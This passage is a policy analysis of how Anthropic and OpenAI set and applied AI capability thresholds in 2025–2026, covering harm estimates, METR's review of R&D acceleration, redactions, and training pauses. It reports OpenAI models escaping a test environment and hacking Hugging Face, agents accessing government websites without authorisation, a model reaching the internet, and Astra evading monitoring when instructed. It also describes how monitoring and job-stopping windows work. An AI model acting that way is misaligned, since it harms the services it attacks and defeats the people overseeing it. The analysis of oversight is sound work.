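They began with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten types of attack. One was ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They assumed 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion a year.

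They then added the model's effect. Mythos Preview had completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, so they assumed that 60% of attacks using it would succeed. They also assumed that AI would increase the number of attempts by 10%. That gives 5,000 extra attacks, of which 3,000 succeed and cause $12 billion of additional harm. Similar calculations for the other nine types brought the total to $67.9 billion a year if the public could use the model freely.

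Finally, they adjusted for how people would get access to the model.

| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with open public access | Added harm per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 200% | 135.8 |
| The public, through the developer's service | 100% | 67.9 |
| The public, with safety filters | 45% to 60% | 39.3 |
| Vetted users | 0.1% to 9% | 0.32 |
| The developer's own staff | Close to 0% | Less than 0.01 |

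The benchmark is the $1 billion figure from California's law. That is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so safeguards would have to remove the other 98.5% of the exposure that comes with open public access. An auditor could try to check a target like that, whereas auditing a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk requires first deciding what the words mean.

The figures are much weaker than the method. Anterola and colleagues present them as illustrations, and say they chose the ten sets of assumptions so that the total would come to $500 billion. The exposure percentages are their own guesses. They compare California's $1 billion, which applies to one incident, with a year's worth of mostly small crimes. They also leave out any help that AI gives to defenders.

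The test result also has little effect on the estimated harm. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, for which the researchers assumed the model's effect instead of measuring it in the simulated attack. Under this calculation, a model that never completed the attack would still have added about $49.9 billion in harm, roughly 50 times the benchmark. The calculation therefore doesn't justify requiring safeguards only once a model completes the attack.

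However, one assumption lowers the estimate. The researchers counted only the extra attempts and assumed the model would not help criminals who were already active. If those criminals also used the model and their success rate in the ransomware example rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm from that type of attack would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

Perhaps for these reasons, the paper's proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. It would require extra safeguards once a model's rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishably above zero. The researchers justify this by the change they observed, since no model before 2026 had completed the attack. The test would fix the software and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. The allowance must be fixed because performance kept improving with larger allowances, so a model that fails at one level might succeed at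 the next.

To keep one lucky result from deciding the matter, they would calculate a margin of error and require its lower end to be above zero. But with the method they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so a single success in ten would still trigger the threshold. The test is also likely to miss a model that succeeds only occasionally. A model that completes the attack one time in 20 has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, but only about an 8% chance of failing all 50 if it is given that many, so the result depends on the number of attempts as well as the cut-off.

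The researchers could not produce even a provisional threshold for biological weapons. Estimates for cyberattacks can be checked against records of past attacks, but there are almost no records of sophisticated modern biological attacks. The researchers also found no biological test that covered the whole process, that more than one organisation had validated, and that models had not already mastered. They describe what a threshold would look like if experts supplied the missing estimates, and they say the practical stages of an attack are the most important to measure.

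### Can developers fix their tests in advance?

Anthropic says in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The company specified its tests in advance until October 2024. It stopped because such tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

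The history of testing supports this argument. Models have reached about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so it no longer distinguishes well between the strongest ones. They have also mastered OpenAI's written questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best model completed the simulated network attack in none of ten attempts in February 2026, but in six in April. A company that committed in 2023 to a particular test and score might now be measuring something every new model can do.

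Anthropic's replacement is in one respect stricter than a fixed test. Since 2024, the company has required staff to make a positive case that a model is safe enough, so a low score on one test is no longer sufficient. A model could pass a fixed list of tests just by being weak at everything on it, but staff making a case for safety have to address any evidence that turns up, including results from tests nobody had thought of when the company wrote its policy.

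But this reply only covers the choice of tests. It does not explain why a company cannot say how likely a catastrophe must be before it becomes unacceptable, or how large an increase in a novice's chances counts as significant. Those are value judgments, which do not go out of date with each new model. If a company revised its tests every few months but kept these figures fixed, outsiders could see whether the new tests measured the same danger better or were merely easier to pass.

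Developers can also commit to tests for one model at a time. Anthropic set its threshold of 2 for the uplift trial before it knew the results, even though it could not have chosen that trial years earlier. A company could publish the tests, the conditions and the worrying scores for each model shortly before testing begins, then choose new ones for the next model. It might have to withhold questions about biological weapons, since they could help an attacker, but it could still show them to an outside reviewer.

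Anthropic concedes that relying on arguments has a drawback, because one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, an argument that satisfies Anthropic's staff might not satisfy OpenAI's, and neither company's threshold provides a score that an outsider could use to settle the disagreement.

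## Who decides whether a threshold has been reached?

One Anthropic threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, includes a number that an outsider could in principle check. In 2026 Anthropic and its outside reviewers used much the same figures for that pace but described them differently. In November Anthropic formally determined that it had met the threshold, relying on forecasts that the public cannot see.

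### What Anthropic means by doubling

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets two alternative tests. The company's models would meet the first if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

The second test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the usual rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

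The pace of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a company that achieves about 81-fold growth in one year has doubled its pace.

Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. The second requirement stops a company from choosing an unusually slow period as its baseline and declaring that it has doubled its speed.

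The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast. Benchmark scores measure finished models, so they reveal a faster pace only after the research is done. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing the evidence for it.

### How the wording changed

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) concluded on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, but acknowledged relying on assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule it out. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and changed the threshold to a model that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

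Readers pointed out that the threshold could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the progress of AI, which is much harder to double. Compute and algorithms each normally triple in a year, which together gives 9-fold growth, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one.

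*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. The model gives equal weight to researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments, so the pace is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as the easy discoveries run out.

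The choice of meaning could therefore decide whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at the non-profit METR, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. If Kwa is right, Anthropic had met the threshold under the productivity reading by the second quarter of the year.

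The July revision also clarified that the threshold is not reached if AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI's help, but that help kept it at the old rate. AI would have doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic decided that this would not count because the threshold is meant to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development.

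Both changes fit that purpose, so they are weak evidence of bad faith, even though they made the threshold harder to reach than under its broadest reading. Anthropic acknowledged in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic's February risk report put the chance of a catastrophe from models automating research at "very low". METR agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about using the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse for the survey to be much use in judging overall risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

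METR reached its own conclusion from other evidence, including its tests of Opus 4.6. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published a second review to cover the changes. The second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The August report covered an unreleased system, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic still judged that the doubling threshold had not been met, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Zinner quotes Anthropic's public estimate that research had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2".

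The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and published its findings on 5 November. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, two years of normal progress would take a year and about five and a half days. "Less than 2" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. The criticism is fair because reaching 2 has consequences under the policy, and no method of measuring AI progress can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

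METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. The public learned METR's view 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at almost double its old pace, it would have made more than seven months' worth of normal progress in that time.

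### METR's own measurement

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

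The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

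Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so someone with access only to Anthropic's public models would have seen less acceleration.

METR also considered evidence beyond the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. How far those gains extend to open-ended work is uncertain, and Anthropic's threshold refers to AI's capabilities as a whole.

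The result also depends on the baseline, which the February wording set as 2018–2024, a period mostly before reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to those models. Against that baseline, Anthropic's pace in 2026 would probably look more than twice as fast, but some of the difference would come from the invention of reasoning models rather than from AI automating research.

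METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. That easily satisfies a requirement that AI's contribution be plausible and substantial, but it complicates the baseline. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.18. The new pace is only about 1.6 times that. On a strict reading of the July policy, Anthropic has to double the pace it would have reached without AI, as well as the old pace, so it might have to rise well above twice the old pace to meet the threshold.

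Researchers' own impressions do little to help decide whether a threshold has been reached. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. Cotra notes that this closely matches the tenfold gain in her model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and had already warned in its February review that similar surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

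### How likely was a true rate of 2?

The interval around METR's estimate can be converted into a rough probability. Suppose the logarithm of the true rate follows a normal distribution centred on ln 1.9. A 95% interval covers 3.92 standard deviations, so

standard deviation = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.159

On a log scale, a rate of 2 is about 0.32 standard deviations above the centre of 1.9 ((ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159), so the chance that the true rate is 2 or more is about 37%.

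This figure is only illustrative. The probability rises to 56% if the distribution is centred on 2.05, the middle of METR's interval on a logarithmic scale, instead of 1.9. A confidence interval describes how reliable a method is over repeated use, so reading it as the odds on one true value requires further assumptions. Brinsa adds that the interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty that produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

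Even if everyone accepted the 37%, they could still disagree about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, because the answer depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt.

| When to treat the threshold as reached | Central estimate needed, with this much uncertainty | Result with METR's figures |
|---|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval is above 2 | About 2.7 | Not reached |
| A rate of 2 or more is likelier than not | 2 | Not reached at 37%, reached at 56% |
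| The 95% interval does not rule out 2 | About 1.5 | Reached |

A threshold of 2 can thus work like a threshold of 1.5 or 2.7, depending on the standard of proof. Anthropic's policy requires the contribution of automation to be "plausible", but does not specify how confident the company must be that the pace has doubled or will double. In August, Anthropic could therefore consider a doubling plausible and still report that it had not met the threshold. If the policy had required it to assume a doubling until the evidence ruled one out, Anthropic would have had to report from the same figures that it had met the threshold.

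The right standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. METR calls this an early-warning threshold. A false alarm would mean extra scrutiny for a company whose models were improving only 1.7 times as fast as before. A missed alarm could leave a company relying on weak safeguards while AI sped up its own development. This favours putting the burden of proof on the company, though the argument would be weaker if crossing the threshold meant a long halt.

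Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version. Her view does not contradict that of the researchers who leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July, because she was writing about November.

### Three prospectuses and a system card

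Anthropic announced its own determination in the prospectus for its planned public stock sale. The prospectus had to describe the risks to investors, who may be able to sue over misleading statements. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph.

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact |
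| 2 November 2026 | It had already failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

The third version also dropped a statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic explained that it based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

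The day before the third filing, Anthropic published the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers.

Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. A rate of progress exists only across a series of models, so the July wording fits a company better than it fits any single model. But other parts of the policy still refer to individual models. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses this threshold, and some of the company's duties depend on that label. After 10 November, it was unclear whether any of Anthropic's models had met the threshold, although the company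 had.

In August, Anthropic chose the more reassuring description of a borderline figure. In November, while still "evaluating the implications", it declared the threshold met without waiting for proof from current models. The case therefore does not show a company simply delaying bad news. Relying on a forecast allowed Anthropic to decide sooner but gave the public less to check.

### Who has the final word?

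Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, both co-founders, have the final say on the company's risk reports. McCandlish also makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. The two executives share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing its own risks with those from other developers.

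The policy requires an outside review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. If it decides that a model has not reached the threshold, it does not have to let an outsider check that decision. Requiring a review whenever the estimate comes close to the threshold, for instance at 1.5, could fix this.

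Anthropic gave METR access without waiting for the rule to require it. Since April the trust has also been able to request an outside review, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the risk reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but observed that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

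The terms of METR's work improved during the autumn. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's earlier review, which covered a different part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed this veto right and reported that Anthropic had made no redactions. For the November study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also kept control of its methods and conclusions but had no say in Anthropic's determination.

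### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its own determination five days later. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are also missing.

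Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster.

This reason for the redactions has some force, because a full account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help a less careful company do the same, which would make the danger worse. But it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material it applies to. METR did not endorse the reason, and said the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". That judgement is a limited substitute for seeing the evidence, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations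 and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

Keeping methods secret also doesn't justify being vague about results. Anthropic could have written "about 2" in August without telling a rival anything useful. It could also publish the probability it assigned to a doubling and the probability at which it would declare the threshold met, while keeping its forecasts private.

Anthropic now has to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. Until July, it had to show them to all staff with regular clearance. Employees who see the complete reports can object if the public version is misleading, but they work for the company that wrote it.

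Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get METR's report at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. If Congress kept that evidence confidential, it could examine the forecasts without giving them to Anthropic's competitors. The public would still have to trust someone else's reading of the forecasts, but that reader would no longer need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

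## What have companies done when a threshold was reached?

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on capability thresholds well before November 2026, when Anthropic determined it had met its threshold for doubled progress. In 2025 each company added safeguards to a model that might have crossed a threshold, and released it without announcing a delay. In 2026 both companies stopped or postponed work, but written thresholds required only some of those decisions.

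### Safeguards without a delay

In 2025, Anthropic's policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not determined that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model.

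In one trial, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with Opus 4's help and 25% without it, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio in the protocol-writing trial described earlier was 1.82. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. The result was below that limit, so comparing the two ratios alone would have given a company no reason to act. But each score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been above the limit.

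The new protections included classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations and block help with these weapons. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, shortly after narrowing its ASL-3 security standard. Safeguards like these cost money to run, and an earlier research version of the classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to answer users. But Anthropic had the safeguards ready in time and released Opus 4 on the day it activated ASL-3.

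Two months later, OpenAI made its first High classification for biological and chemical risk, for ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer. It too lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but added the safeguards anyway. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had outlined its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was also planning as though new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

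The lack of delay could mean that the thresholds had little effect, or that the companies prepared their safeguards in advance. Anthropic's threshold does seem to have shaped what the company built, since it aimed its ASL-3 classifiers at the weapons named in the threshold and not at misuse in general. However, neither case shows what a company would do with a valuable model whose safeguards were not ready.

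### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the threshold for Critical cyber capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that a month earlier, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services. OpenAI had responded to the hacks by pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

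OpenAI's documents suggest that the Astra finding did not start the two-week pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by 4 August, before the finding. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. But the August post gives Astra's possible Critical rating as a second reason for slowing down in general, and that concern may have prolonged the hold on OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August.

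The threshold had a clearer effect on work with Astra itself. OpenAI paused any internal activity involving the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, although it required such monitoring of its other leading models only in reinforcement learning and evaluations.

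OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run the models. This is a much smaller commitment than 20% of the company's total compute. If a quarter of OpenAI's compute went to monitored work, the monitoring would add about 5% to the total. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

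OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt at the Critical level only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by writing down a standard, although it must separately have safeguards in place during development. None of its announcements about Astra describes a complete halt. OpenAI listed stricter controls on the day it disclosed Astra's possible Critical rating, and continued work that met them.

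OpenAI published the formal rating on 1 September, in the same post where it concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so the rating could do little to stop the release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later, 27 days after its first public warning. OpenAI did not disclose when it would otherwise have released Astra, so the delay may have been longer or shorter than 27 days.

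OpenAI relied on judgement in deciding to release Astra and named no score that the model had to reach. In tests that tried to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards switched off. Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of those tests, and Astra in none. But when researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, which weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI relies on. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

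### OpenAI's second pause and a withheld model

OpenAI stopped again 23 days after restarting its large run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had also disclosed agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An incident prompted the pause, and OpenAI did not use a capability score to decide when to stop or resume.

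During the pause, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The company had planned an October release and instead released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, a delay of roughly a month.

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models this capable, so OpenAI may have been applying a written rule, but Jain cited no provision or score. The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a commercial product without using a numeric threshold. It is much less useful for predicting the next decision, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how far the model fell short of the company's standard.

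On the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would require OpenAI to justify continuing a run even if no incident had given it a reason to stop.

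### Thirty-five seconds to stop a job

OpenAI has set numeric limits on how quickly it must react. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, which an auditor could test by timing it.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If both steps took the full time, a model could keep working for an hour before anyone stopped it, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. By November, OpenAI had made jobs stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model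 has reached the internet, which removed the wait for that one important danger.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic announced three measures on 30 November. The first was the delay of at least six weeks before pretraining its next model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the second, a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the third, a promise to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable.

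In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic had determined 20 days earlier that it had met the threshold for doubled progress, but he did not attribute the delay to that either. The determination may have influenced the decision, but the company presented the delay as its own choice.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers may be a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the delay, because the first group moved indefinitely.

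Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, or about $105 billion at its $1.5 trillion debut valuation. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay, particularly as rumours of a cryptography breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend.

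### How much time do the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effects of Anthropic's measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

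The 14-day wait should have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to every new frontier model and slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how far both waits would postpone superintelligence.

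| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland describes his figures as medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he also generously assumed that it would apply to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it might achieve less than the table shows.

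Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They compare their result with the aim Amodei (2026) set out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, and suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 37-day delay is about a tenth of a year. Häggström finds the 14-day promise so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would total only 12 weeks.

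These criticisms are convincing if the pretraining delay is meant to postpone dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic's main stated reason for it was to improve security and alignment before training the model. A hundred people working for six weeks do almost 12 person-years of work, which could make the model's weights much harder to steal even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days. Anthropic could make it easier to judge whether the work achieved enough by publishing the security and alignment results it requires before training starts.

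Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what should trigger a slowdown. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's proposal to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei's approach could permit rapid progress as long as safeguards kept up, while a cap would slow research without anyone having to judge whether safeguards had kept up. OpenAI's record gives some support to Lifland's preference, because the company repeatedly had to judge its own safeguards and found another containment failure within weeks of raising its standards.

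### Which actions did a written threshold require?

| Decision | What a written threshold required | What leaders chose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Stronger protections unless staff could show that the model was below the threshold | To activate them without waiting for a definite finding |
| OpenAI's first High classification, July 2025 | Safeguards before the release of a High model | To treat the model as High without definitive evidence |
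| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, August 2026 | Safeguards during development at Critical | To apply them before confirming the rating, and to continue work that met them |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, summer 2026 | Nothing that OpenAI cited as the cause | To stop some training after the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Nothing that OpenAI cited | To stop after a containment failure, and when to resume |
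| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Possibly safeguards against misalignment | Where to set the bar |
| Anthropic's three measures, November 2026 | Nothing that Anthropic cited | Their length, scope and conditions for ending |

Written thresholds most clearly influenced the first three decisions. All three thresholds described a capability in words, and the companies acted because they could not confidently place the model below them. No published number determined any of the seven decisions. Anthropic's ratio of 2.8 came closest, but the company acted even though the measured result was below 2.8.

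OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a numeric threshold for AI that improves itself. A model counts as Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of pace rather than a fivefold increase, so a company could cross it long before it had to halt under OpenAI's. OpenAI did not cite its own threshold for any of its 2026 pauses.

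Most of the numbers in the 2026 cases, including six weeks, 14 days and 35 seconds, describe the response. Leaders chose these figures freely, but once they have announced them, others can catch them if they miss them. If Anthropic starts pretraining early, or uses a new frontier model for capabilities research on the tenth day, its embedded evaluators could notice. The 14-day wait is the less secure of the two commitments, because Anthropic adopted it "as an experiment" and could end it without breaking its word.

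## How can a numeric threshold be gamed?

A company can game a numeric threshold by meeting the number in a way that defeats the threshold's purpose. The best evidence of this comes from French employment law and American accounting. There is less evidence about AI developers, partly because they disclose so little.

### Goodhart's law

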